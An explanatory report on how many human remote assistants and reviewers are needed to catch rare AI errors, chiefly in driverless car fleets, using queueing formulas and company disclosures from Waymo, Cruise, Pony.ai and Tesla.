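# Rare AI errors and the number of people needed to catch them

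## What is the long tail of AI errors, and what do human checkers do about it?

Companies use AI systems to drive cars, remove prohibited posts from social media and write software. These systems get most of their work right but fail in a small, highly varied set of cases. Companies employ people to catch those failures or help the system past them. The number of people they need depends on how many such cases there are and how much work they have people check to find them.

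For example, a driverless car may reach a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and its software cannot determine whether a lane has closed or only shifted. According to *Fleet response* (2024), by the robotaxi company Waymo, the car may then send a question to a person in a distant office about which lane the cones close. That person sees live video from the car's exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The person answers or, in the hardest situations, proposes a path. The software treats the reply as one more input and stays in control of the car. Sometimes the car stops anyway, and Waymo may have to send someone to retrieve it.

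Driverless trucks work in much the same way. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gave the example of an "unusual road closure" as a situation where an Aurora truck would benefit from human judgment. If nobody replies, the truck should make a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. The industry calls this kind of help remote assistance. A distant person gives advice while the vehicle continues to drive itself, whereas in remote driving the person controls the vehicle.

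### The long tail and the nines

A case here is one unit of AI work that can be right or wrong, such as a driving decision, a moderation decision or a change to a program. The residual error rate, e, is the share of cases the AI gets wrong before any person checks them.

The long tail gets its name from a graph that ranks the kinds of situation a system encounters by how often each occurs. The curve starts high, with a few very common kinds, then flattens into a long, low stretch of rare ones. Engineers deal with the common kinds early, so much of the remaining error comes from the many rare ones combined.

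Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that is right 99% of the time has two nines, one that is right 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine divides the error rate by ten. At one million cases a day, going from two nines to three cuts the number of errors people need to catch from 10,000 a day to 1,000.

| Cases right | Residual error rate | Errors per day | Average gap between errors |
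|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10,000 | 9 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 100 | 14 minutes |

The number of nines in a reliability figure depends on what counts as one case, which is partly a matter of choice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's cars were driving over four million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, or roughly ten miles per ride. If such a fleet made one error every 10,000 miles, it would be 99.99% reliable per mile but about 99.9% reliable per ride. The number of nines also doesn't distinguish a car that hesitates too long at a junction from one that drives into a work zone.

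### Why the last errors are hard to remove

Suppose a system is right 99.99% of the time and its errors fall evenly across 1,000 kinds of situation. At a million cases a day it makes 100 errors daily, but each kind appears only once every ten days on average. An engineer who wants 50 examples of one kind, to work out what goes wrong and retrain the software, waits about 500 days. Fixing that kind completely then lowers the daily count from 100 to 99.9. Confirming the fix also takes time, because even if it had done nothing, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing no recurrence in ten days.

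Real tails are not so even, and engineers can simulate a situation once they know about it, but learning that it exists is harder. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, a mathematical study of how to staff a remote support center, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) traced the industry's doubts about fully driverless cars to the number of exceptional circumstances on the road. They quoted John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, as saying "you don't know what you don't know." They also cited an estimate that it might take up to hundreds of billions of miles of driving to establish with confidence that driverless cars are as reliable as human drivers.

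Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described improving reliability as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work." At a million cases a day, going from 90% to 99% removes 90,000 daily errors, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes only 900 for what Karpathy says is the same amount of work.

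This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, not a measurement. Karpathy put Tesla's progress over about five years at "maybe three nines or two nines". Patel objected that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which newer general-purpose models already supply, so other fields might move faster. Karpathy doubted how much of this the models really supply without further work, and thought the same pattern applied to production software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel added that a human driver, by his figures, makes a mistake about every seven years, while a coding agent with the same error rate would make one far sooner because it works constantly.

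The companies' own records fit the general picture, with some complications. Motional told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, after it had improved how its software changes lanes and otherwise gets around obstructions. So a common kind of difficulty can shrink a great deal. However, these are shares, and Motional gave no totals. If every other kind of request had held steady, the total would have fallen by almost 90%; if the others had grown, it might have fallen much less or not at all.

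Waymo's recalls, which mostly mean software updates, read like a partial inventory of a tail:

- In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles during an investigation into cars that had passed stopped school buses, an episode covered in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is the federal body that investigates transport accidents.
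- In May 2026 the problem was standing water. The road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026) put the number of driving systems affected at 3,791.
- In June it was closed freeway construction zones, with 3,871 systems affected according to NHTSA (2026).
- In November, as reported by Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, it was closed freeway lanes and intersections under manual control.

Waymo's problem with construction zones appears to have returned after the June recall. On November 5, less than five months later, three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on U.S. Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, California's motor vehicle department barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways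 on November 11, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every market. One plausible explanation is that construction zones have many different layouts, and a repair can cover some and miss others. Growth also adds to the situations the cars must handle. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that cars in 15 American cities kept meeting situations they had no script for.

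### Four ways of using people

In the construction-site example, people respond when the system sends a request. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, stressed in a letter to Markey that the company's agents do not watch any particular vehicle or group of vehicles. A request goes to an available agent with the right certification, who typically handles it in seconds and then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. One person can serve many vehicles this way, but sees only what the system sends.

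Continuous watching avoids that drawback, because a person may notice an error that the software has missed. When Daw and colleagues wrote, each autonomous car typically had a safety driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over. But this ties one person to each car at all times, which the researchers called inefficient at scale. It also requires as many people for a car that errs once a year as for one that errs once an hour.

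A company can also require a person to approve every case before it takes effect. The checking work then grows in proportion to the number of cases, however good the AI becomes. Some driverless fleets require approval only in unusual situations and let ordinary driving go ahead without it. When a Motional car meets atypical traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and sends a proposed plan, and Motional's agents approve it or suggest another. May Mobility's agents approve maneuvers that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behavior.

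The remaining option is to audit a sample of cases afterwards. This is too late to prevent the errors it finds, but it lets a company estimate how often the system fails, including in cases that nobody thought to question. Companies can audit the human helpers in the same way. In its reply to Markey, Tesla described random audits of help requests to check whether its remote staff had acted correctly, and Waymo's team leads use sampled events to find gaps in agents' knowledge.

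Most organizations combine these methods, but the mix differs across the three fields discussed here. Operators of driverless fleets mainly step in when a vehicle signals for help. Content moderators also largely review what has been flagged, either by users or by the software, and platforms audit samples of the decisions that no moderator saw. With coding agents, the traditional safeguard is for a programmer to read and approve a proposed change before it is merged into the main codebase.

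### Why the flag rate sets the staffing

The flag rate, f, is the share of cases that go to a person. It is 100% if a person must approve every case, and 0.1% if a person audits one case in a thousand. If the software flags cases itself, f depends on how uncertain it must be before it flags one. Engineers choose that threshold, and they can set it so that f is far above or far below e.

An invented example shows why the difference between errors and requests for help matters. Suppose a system handles a million cases a day, makes 100 errors and sends 10,000 requests for help. The requests include 60 of the errors, and the other 40 go through without review. If engineers halve the number of errors but leave the threshold for asking unchanged, the staff still receive roughly 10,000 cases a day. If the engineers instead eliminate 9,000 needless requests and no errors, the staff have a tenth of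 the work.

Many requests are unnecessary by design. McNamara wrote that Waymo's software requests help when more context might be useful, even if it could proceed confidently, and that it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. During a large power outage in San Francisco, cars that could already treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops still sent requests for confirmation, The Spokesman-Review reported. Each such request can take up an agent's attention when there is no error to prevent. Waymo therefore bases its staffing on the frequency of requests, which it tracks by city and time of day. McNamara added that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, though software can improve without sending fewer requests.

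Errors that the software makes without asking for help are the more dangerous mismatch. The June recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gave two possible causes for cars driving through closed construction zones: the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognize the construction zone. Nothing prompts the software to ask about a construction zone it has not recognized, so having more staff waiting for questions would not help.

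A request can also go wrong after it reaches a person. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. In the NTSB's preliminary account, the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. The car had behaved correctly until the agent replied, so this failure came from the checking and does not belong in the residual error rate, although the software also failed to reject the bad advice.

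Outsiders cannot work out f for any American fleet. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. The senator's staff consider that frequency key to how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo counters that the raw number of requests does not matter for understanding how well its software performs. Waymo has a point about errors, since a cautious system may request help often and still drive well. But the number matters a great deal for how many people the company must employ. Without it, the public has only headcounts to go on, such as the roughly 70 agents Waymo had on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026.

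## How does an error rate turn into a number of people?

An AI system handles V cases per hour and flags a fraction f of them (the flag rate), so V × f cases reach the staff every hour. If a person spends an average of h hours on each flagged case (the handling time), the staff receive V × f × h hours of work per hour. This figure, called the load, is also the average number of people busy at any moment.

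If 1,000 driverless cars are on the road and each needs help once every 10 hours, then counting each hour of driving as one case makes V 1,000 per hour and f 10%. That gives 100 requests an hour. At 3 minutes each, they take 300 minutes, or 5 hours, of work, so the load is 5, meaning that on average five people are busy helping a car. This calculation uses only averages, so it holds however irregularly the requests arrive, as long as the staff eventually answer them all.

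The residual error rate, e, affects the load even though it is not in the formula. It acts partly through f, since some errors prompt a request, and somebody later has to repair the errors that nobody caught. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this later work in a model of an organization that uses AI to draft text or code. In this model, the human time per AI task is the time spent checking it plus any time the same team later spends on corrections, complaints and repairs.

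In an invented example, a team reviews 200 AI-written code changes a day at 15 minutes each, which takes 50 hours. If 2% of the changes contain an error that escapes review, and each error takes 5 hours to repair, the team spends another 20 hours on repairs. If the reviewers speed up to 10 minutes per change and twice as many errors escape, reviewing falls to 33 hours but repairs rise to 40, so the total goes up from 70 hours to 73. A short review time can therefore be misleading, because it leaves out the time spent on repairs.

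### Why a load of five needs about ten seats

A seat is one position staffed at a given moment. A load of 5 needs more than five seats because requests arrive at random. Some hours bring 85 and others 115, and staff cannot use the idle minutes of a quiet hour in a busy one. With only five seats, the backlog would tend to grow without limit.

Requests often have to wait even when staff have plenty of free time. If a single person is busy half the time, a request that arrives at random has a 50% chance of having to wait. If requests take 3 minutes on average and vary in the way the standard model assumes, those that have to wait do so for an average of 6 minutes.

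For more than one seat, call centers commonly calculate the chance of waiting with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang. With load a and s seats, where s is greater than a:

chance of waiting = W ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s−1)! + W)

W = (aˢ/s!) × s/(s − a)

The terms 1, a, a²/2! and so on give the relative likelihood that nobody is busy, that one person is busy, that two are busy, and so on. W covers every situation in which all the seats are occupied, however long the queue. The formula divides W by the total, which gives the share of the time that a new request would have to wait. For a load of 5 and 3-minute requests, it gives these results:

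| Seats | Chance of waiting | Average wait for those that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 3 minutes |
| 7 | 32% | 90 seconds |
| 8 | 17% | 60 seconds |
| 9 | 8% | 45 seconds |
| 10 | 3.6% | 36 seconds |

A company that wants fewer than 5% of requests to wait therefore needs 10 seats, and its staff will be idle half the time.

Whether that is worth paying for depends on how much waiting costs. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017), a tutorial on the mathematics of large service systems, shows how to find the number of seats that minimizes the combined cost of staff and delay. In the example here, if an hour of a car's waiting costs as much as an hour of staff time, 7 seats is cheapest. The tenth seat is worth adding only if waiting costs at least 15 times as much as staff time. That ratio may be reasonable for a car blocking a traffic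 lane, but it is harder to justify for a suspicious post already hidden from view.

In some cases a deadline matters more than the average loss from waiting. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents that act through software tools, ties the time allowed for a human response to the period in which the agent's action can still be reversed. If the wait for a reviewer is longer than that period, the answer comes too late to reverse the action.

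### Large pools need fewer spare seats

The number of spare seats grows more slowly than the load. The next table varies only the fleet size, with the same request rate, handling time and 5% limit on waiting.

| Vehicles | Load | Seats needed | Vehicles per seat | Share of time staff are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 3 | 33 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 64 | 156 | 78% |

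(At a load of 50, 63 seats come very close, with a 5.1% chance of waiting.)

If the software improves so that each of the 1,000 cars sends a request once every 100 hours instead of once every 10, the table shows the load falling from 5 to 0.5. The company still needs 3 seats, because half of all requests would wait with one seat and 10% would wait with two. This tenfold cut in requests therefore removes 70% of the seats, compared with about 84% when the load falls from 50 to 5.

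A simple approximation, the square-root rule, captures this pattern:

seats ≈ load + β × √load

The rule uses a square root because, if requests are independent and there are always enough staff, the number of people busy varies around the load with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the load. This is about 2 people at a load of 5 and about 7 at a load of 50. The multiplier β sets the safety margin. For a 5% chance of waiting, β is about 1.74, and the rule gives 2, 9 and 63 seats for the three fleets, one fewer than the exact answer each time. In numerical comparisons by van Leeuwaarden and colleagues, the rule was also never off by more than one seat. *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017) traces the idea to Erlang and its formal treatment to the mathematicians Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt.

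Ten separate companies with 1,000 cars each would need 100 seats between them, while one company with all 10,000 cars would need 64. The single company needs fewer because its cars share one queue, so no one sits idle while a car waits, as can happen when the teams are separate.

If a growing company always keeps the same number of spare seats, a rising share of requests will therefore wait. If it keeps a fixed staffing ratio, such as one person on duty for every 100 cars, it will pay for more idle time than it needs. For the same reason, a ratio that works for a fleet of 10,000 may leave a fleet of 100 badly short of help.

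### From seats to employees

A seat staffed around the clock covers 168 hours a week, and a full-time employee typically works 40, so each seat takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 employees before leave and breaks. If each employee is away five weeks a year and takes half an hour of breaks in every eight-hour shift, the number rises to about 5. The fleet of 1,000 cars, with an average of five people busy, would then need about 50 employees.

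The company needs fewer employees if demand falls at night. Suppose the load is 5 for twelve hours and 0.5 for the other twelve. The company then needs 10 seats by day and 3 by night, or 156 seat-hours a day instead of 240. That takes about 27 employees instead of 42, before allowing for leave and breaks. However, the schedule has to follow demand closely, which is difficult because people work shifts of many hours and demand can change within minutes.

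This makes headcounts easy to misread. "One person per 100 cars" could mean people on duty or people on the payroll, which differ by a factor of four or five.

### An estimate for all American driving

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, used the Erlang C formula to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if software drove every vehicle in the country. The estimate was 19,072 operators, assuming each vehicle requested help once every 397 hours and each request took five minutes.

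A simple average gives a much lower number. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) put American driving at 101 billion vehicle-hours a year, or roughly 12 million vehicles on the road at any moment. Those vehicles would make about 29,000 requests an hour, enough to keep an average of about 2,400 seats busy. The published estimate is almost eight times as high, mainly because it covers the busiest hours and counts employees instead of busy seats.

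| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Average load over the year | about 2,400 |
| Load in the busiest hour of a Friday day shift, with 25.3 million vehicles on the road | about 5,300 |
| Adding the busiest hour of the night shift, with 17.7 million vehicles | about 9,000 |
| Adding spare seats so that almost no request waits | 9,536 |
| Doubling the total to cover days off | 19,072 |

The doubling comes from a schedule of 12-hour shifts, four days on and four days off, which averages 42 hours a week. It doesn't account for leave or sickness.

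The spare seats add less than 6%, even though Goodall set a very strict limit on waiting. He required that a vehicle needing help should find no operator free no more often than airline pilots become incapacitated in flight. This allows only about one request in 11,000 to wait. Goodall found that, in such a large pool, tightening the target failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion took only 6.3% more operators.

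The other inputs change the estimate far more. It falls to 4,074 people with one-minute requests and rises to 37,538 with ten-minute requests. With five-minute requests, it is 166,328 if there is one request every 44 hours and about 7.2 million if there is one every hour. The last figure is more than the 4.4 million Americans who Goodall says worked as drivers.

The 397-hour figure is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate, which is how often the company's test cars in California left autonomous mode because the technology failed or a safety driver took over. Goodall had no data on actual requests for help, so he used disengagements as a stand-in and cautioned that future vehicles might request help more often. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's in February 2026, would produce a load of about 0.6. Six seats would meet even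 his strict target, but Waymo has about 70. Some of the gap may reflect other duties or a deliberate reserve, but it suggests that a disengagement rate is a poor guide to how much help a modern fleet requests.

Goodall's figures also show that staffing can fall only so far as requests become rarer. For all of Uber's worldwide driving in 2018, he calculated that 24 operators would be enough if there were one five-minute request every 10,000 hours. If requests were a hundred times rarer, at one every million hours, he found that 4 operators would still be needed. The schedule allows no fewer, because each of the two daily shifts needs one person and another two people cover their days off.

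### When a person drives every trip

Remote driving takes much more operator time per vehicle than remote assistance. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulates a center whose staff remotely drive trucks in the Dutch province of South Holland. A person drives every trip from start to finish, but the center saves on staff because an operator can move to another truck while one is loading or unloading.

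In the researchers' data, the average tour lasted 7.37 hours, of which the truck was traveling for 3.71. A truck on a tour therefore needs a driver about half the time, giving a load of roughly 0.5 per truck. That goes a long way toward explaining the results for a nine-hour working day:

- With 0.6 operators per truck, the trucks finished their tours with almost no delay.
- With 0.5, they waited an average of roughly 4 to 10 minutes, and more than 90% of tours finished on time.
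- With 0.3, the average wait was about 85 minutes, in a scenario where operators also needed three minutes to take over each truck.

One operator can therefore handle about two trucks, compared with 100 cars per seat in the earlier example. The calculation is the same, but each truck creates about 100 times as much work.

The simulation assumes that the center handles 1% of the province's freight tours, that operators need up to three minutes to take over a truck, and that they rest after 4.5 hours of driving. It leaves out everything else a truck driver does, such as looking after the cargo and dealing with customers. If companies had to pay other people to do that work, they would save less.

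For a center open 24 hours a day, the researchers report that 250 operators could handle 800 trucks, saving 67% of labor costs. But their formula assumes all 800 truck drivers are paid for the whole simulated day of about 24.5 hours, although the average tour lasts only 7.37 hours. If each driver were paid for one average tour, the total would be about 5,900 hours, compared with almost 6,400 for staffing the 250 remote seats during the 25.5 hours the simulated operation takes. The saving would then disappear, unless the center could send operators home when demand is low. The nine-hour results are more informative because that working day is closer to the length of a driver's shift.

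### Which assumptions fail in practice

The load formula is simple accounting, but the Erlang C formula rests on stronger assumptions. It assumes that requests arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate, that handling times follow a particular random pattern around a known average, that any free person can take any request, and that every request waits until somebody answers.

The most serious problem is the assumption that requests are independent, because a power outage or a closed road can make many vehicles request help at once. Goodall tested an emergency that put an extra million vehicles on the road during the busiest hour of the night shift. He found that 57% of requests would wait, for an average of only 8 seconds. However, he assumed that each vehicle would still request help at its usual rate, and an emergency that the software handles poorly could raise that rate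 too. Even a single car's request can occupy many people in a design studied by Daw and colleagues, where the software simulates several possible futures and sends them all to remote staff together.

Companies can handle ordinary changes in demand by setting the number of seats separately for each hour. Uncertainty about the forecast is harder to handle. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) examines how to adapt the square-root rule when demand is more volatile than planners expected. A more general version of the rule sets the margin above the load as a multiple of the actual standard deviation of demand, instead of a multiple of the square root of the load. If a load of 50 people has a standard deviation of 15 instead of 7, the margin has to roughly double.

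Handling time is rarely known before a service begins, and a wrong estimate leads to wrong staffing. If requests take six minutes instead of the expected three, the load doubles, and ten seats that looked ample would have no spare capacity. The exact pattern of variation around the average matters less. According to van Leeuwaarden and colleagues, the main features of the square-root rule still hold under much more general assumptions about how long requests take.

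Staff are only partly interchangeable, as Waymo's use of certifications shows. If the load of 5 splits evenly between two groups who cannot help each other, each group needs 6 seats to stay below a 5% chance of waiting, or 12 in total instead of 10. Splitting a small pool further by city, language or vehicle type quickly removes the advantage of size.

The formula assumes that every request waits for an answer, which makes it too pessimistic in some cases. *Does the Erlang C model fit in real call centers?*, by Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison, compared the formula's predictions with a simulation that relaxed many of its assumptions, and found that the predictions could be significantly wrong. It noted that the formula ignores callers who hang up. Most of Waymo's requests end similarly, when the car's software resolves them before an agent replies. Those requests take little or no staff time,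 so a company that counted them all at the full handling time would hire too many people.

Lastly, the formula treats the flag rate as fixed, but a company can change it when staff are overloaded. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a system that decides, case by case, whether to act on its own or refer the matter to a person. The model counts the delay that a referral causes for every case behind it in the queue, so as the backlog grows, the best policy is to refer fewer cases and let the AI decide more of the risky ones. When the AI becomes less reliable, the best response is to refer more, which adds work when the queue may already be long. These results are mathematical and depend on how heavily the model weighs errors and delays. But they suggest that waiting times can be a misleading measure of staffing, because a company with too few people can keep its queue short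 by sending them fewer cases, leaving more errors unreviewed.

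## How many people support a driverless fleet?

The load formula requires a request rate and a handling time, and the main American operators keep both secret. The most nearly complete figures come from Cruise, a robotaxi company whose owner, General Motors, stopped funding it in December 2024.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise released its figures under pressure. In October 2023 in San Francisco, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California withdrew the company's driverless permits, and Cruise grounded its driverless cars everywhere. The New York Times then reported that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. *Robotaxi Economics* (2023), a post on DSHR's Blog, quotes these passages.

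Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News, and a spokesperson gave CNBC more detail. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* carries both replies:

- A car opened a remote assistance session roughly every four to five miles.
- Sessions took up 2–4% of the time the cars spent in driverless mode.
- Cruise had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.
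- Assistants answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds.

These figures fit together fairly well. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles per hour, a car covers 4.5 miles in 18 minutes, and 3% of that time is about 32 seconds, which would be the average session length. Sessions varied a lot, though. Vogt said the car itself resolved many of them before anyone looked, and many others were quick requests for confirmation. A few took longer because the assistant had to guide the car through a tricky situation. According to the spokesperson's statement in Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, cars often opened a session before it was certain that they needed help, for example when construction blocked the planned path.

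If each car needs help 3% of the time and 400 cars are on the road, an average of 12 need help at any moment. With one assistant per 20 cars, or 20 assistants, the Erlang C formula predicts that about 2.4% of sessions would have to wait. About 1% would wait longer than three seconds, which agrees with Cruise's claim that more than 98% are answered within that time. The less favorable ends of the ranges, 4% and one assistant per 20 cars, don't fit that claim. An average of 16 cars would need help at once, and about a quarter of sessions would wait. Cruise would then have needed closer to one assistant per 15 cars.

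Vogt added that Cruise had deliberately overstaffed its small fleet to cope with local bursts of requests. He expected a larger fleet to need fewer assistants per car, which is the advantage of large pools described earlier.

The figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle refers to people on the payroll, and Vogt believed it also included those who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. If it applied to all 400 cars, Cruise had about 600 operations workers. Staffing 20 to 27 remote assistance seats, at about five employees per seat, would take 100 to 135 of them, so roughly four out of five would have done other work.

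The blog *Robotaxi Economics* concluded, more harshly, that most of the human work came from software that could not cope with the city's traffic. It guessed that a car would need a visit for charging or cleaning about every 40 miles, and noted that assistants stepped in far more often. This comparison leaves out how long each job takes. In 40 miles a Cruise car would have had about nine sessions, which at 32 seconds each add up to less than five minutes. A single 15-minute cleaning would take about three times as long.

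Hiring more remote staff also doesn't help when information reaches them too late. Fortune (2024) described Cruise's control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, where agents watched the fleet around the clock. On the night of the October crash, they received a three-second video only after the car had misclassified the collision and begun to pull over with the woman underneath. Having more agents on duty would not have made the video arrive sooner.

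### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, which is 43 cars per agent, more than twice Cruise's ratio. But that overstates how many cars an agent supports, because many of the 3,000 are charging, in a depot for cleaning or repair, or parked until demand picks up.

The distance the fleet drives gives a better comparison. Seventy seats staffed for all 168 hours a week come to 11,760 seat-hours. Waymo's cars drove just over four million miles a week, so each seat-hour supported about 340 miles of driving. Waymo did not give the cars' average speed, which is needed to work out how many moving cars each seat supported.

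| Assumed average speed | Cars moving at a typical moment | Share of the fleet | Moving cars per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | about 1,590 | 53% | 23 |
| 20 mph | about 1,190 | 40% | 17 |
| 25 mph | about 950 | 32% | 14 |

So Waymo probably had close to the 15 to 20 cars per person that Cruise reported more than two years earlier. Waymo's software may still have needed less help, because the 70 include the Event Response Team, senior staff who deal with collisions, talk to police and riders, arrange towing and collect data for regulators. One crash could occupy one of them for longer than a hundred ordinary questions. Agents also do tasks as simple as checking whether a car is occupied or clean, according to McNamara's letter to Markey.

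Waymo probably keeps some of the seats in reserve. It runs four centers, one each in Arizona and Michigan and two in the Philippines, and if one fails, its work moves to the others. If the four were the same size and any three had to handle the full load, the company would need a third more seats than the load requires. The Event Response Team works only in the United States, so agents in the Philippines cannot take over its work.

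The disclosure does imply an upper limit on how much help the cars received, because 70 agents who were busy every minute could have given the fleet at most about 10.6 seconds of attention per mile. Cruise's cars received help for 3% of their driving time, which at 15 miles per hour is about 7.2 seconds per mile. If Waymo's cars had needed that much, about 48 of the 70 agents would have been busy on average. If they had needed one second per mile, the average would have been fewer than seven. Waymo's published numbers are consistent with either rate, although the lower one would mean a remarkably large reserve of agents.

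McNamara reported that requests per mile had fallen, which suggests a lower figure but doesn't settle it. Waymo expects the improvement to continue and plans to adjust its staffing, but the total number of requests also depends on how fast the fleet grows. If miles driven triple while requests per mile fall by two-thirds, the total stays the same.

Requests that cars resolve before an agent answers can also add work. If an agent has already spent ten seconds studying the scene, the request has taken up that time even though the car receives no advice.

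Whatever the exact workload, Waymo needs far fewer assistants than a taxi company would need drivers. Driving four million miles a week at 15 to 25 miles per hour would take between 4,000 and 6,700 full-time drivers. Filling 70 assistant seats takes about 300 to 350 employees, depending on leave and breaks. *Robotaxi Economics* compared Cruise's 1.5 workers per car with one human driver working an eight-hour day, and concluded that the robotaxi cost more. But Waymo's cars in 2026 averaged 190 miles a day, seven days a week, which takes roughly 8 to 13 hours a day at the same speeds. A human-driven car on that schedule would need 1.3 to 2.2 full-time drivers. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how many hours a day the cars are in use.

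### Pony.ai and the Chinese guideline

Pony.ai, one of China's largest robotaxi companies, has been more willing to publish a ratio, mostly in calls with investors. In its *First Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), chief technology officer Tiancheng Lou reported one remote assistant for every 20 vehicles, compared with one for every three a year earlier.

Lou gave two examples of how the company had reduced the work. The software could now interpret a traffic officer's gestures without human support, which is an improvement in driving. Staff also no longer had to confirm a passenger's status or inspect the cabin at each pickup and drop-off. Removing those routine checks could save a great deal of staff time on a busy service, even if it prevented no driving errors.

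The ratio may describe capacity more than actual staffing, so a company might have more people on duty than it implies. On the same call, James Peng, the chief executive, gave the ratio as "up to 20" and said one assistant could effectively monitor that many vehicles. In August 2025, on the *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Peng said he was confident of reaching one assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of the year.

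The 2026 figures are harder to interpret. In August, Lou said in his prepared remarks that the number of vehicles per worker had "improved significantly" for both ground staff and remote assistants, but gave no figure (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). By November he was saying that 100 robotaxis needed only three people for daily operation, according to *小马智行* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article pointed out that Pony had not fully explained whether the three included remote assistants, engineering support or headquarters staff.

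Three people per 100 cars is one per 33, close to the 2025 target for remote assistants alone. If "three people" means three seats staffed around the clock, filling them would take about 15 employees per 100 cars. Pony had 481 operations employees at the end of 2025 and 2,768 robotaxis on September 30, 2026, or about 17 employees per 100 cars if the workforce had not grown in between. The three-person figure is therefore compatible with Pony's headcount if it means three on duty, but not if it means three on the payroll, unless partners or contractors did most of the work.

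Regulation may partly explain the earlier ratio of one to three. In December 2023 China's Ministry of Transport issued a trial guideline on the safety of automated vehicles in commercial transport. It allowed fully driverless taxis to operate in designated areas with a remote safety officer instead of one on board, if the city government agreed. It also called for at least one remote officer for every three vehicles, which was Pony's ratio in early 2024. Some of the increase from 3 to 20 vehicles per person could therefore reflect a change in how the company or local officials applied the guideline, although Lou credited the technology.

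For 2,768 cars, a minimum of this kind would require 923 people on duty, almost twice Pony's entire operations workforce at the end of 2025. If the cars needed as much help as Cruise's did, an officer with three cars would be busy about 9% of the time. The minimum makes sense if regulators want someone to watch each car, or want a reserve for an emergency such as the San Francisco blackout. But it removes most of the financial reward for software that needs less help, because the company must employ the same number of officers anyway.

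It is unclear whether the ministry has changed the ratio. When an analyst asked about new rules during the *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Peng said that most policy discussions in China and abroad concerned safe operation and had no direct impact on Pony's business. He gave no staffing requirement. In August he said China was entering a phase of higher standards for large fleets, including proof of driverless ability and a verified safety record. Pony's own ratios since 2025 would breach the guideline if every assistant counted as a remote safety officer and the limit applied to all its Chinese cars, so either the limit has loosened in practice or Pony's ratios and the guideline cover different groups of staff.

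### Tesla's low-speed remote driving

Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car themselves, which most of the other American companies rule out. In Tesla's letter to Markey, Karen Steakley, a policy director, wrote that operators may do this temporarily after every other kind of help has failed. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less and its software grants access, and they can't exceed 10 miles per hour. Before taking control, they can change the route, restart a system or nudge the car forward or back.

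Remote driving probably has a small effect on staffing in the control room and a larger one on the street. An operator can do nothing else while driving a car, but moving it 300 feet at 10 miles per hour takes only about 20 seconds. Steakley wrote that remote driving was meant to avoid waiting for a first responder or a Tesla field worker to move the car manually. If a field worker's trip takes half an hour, remote driving saves time even if preparing and moving the car takes a few minutes.

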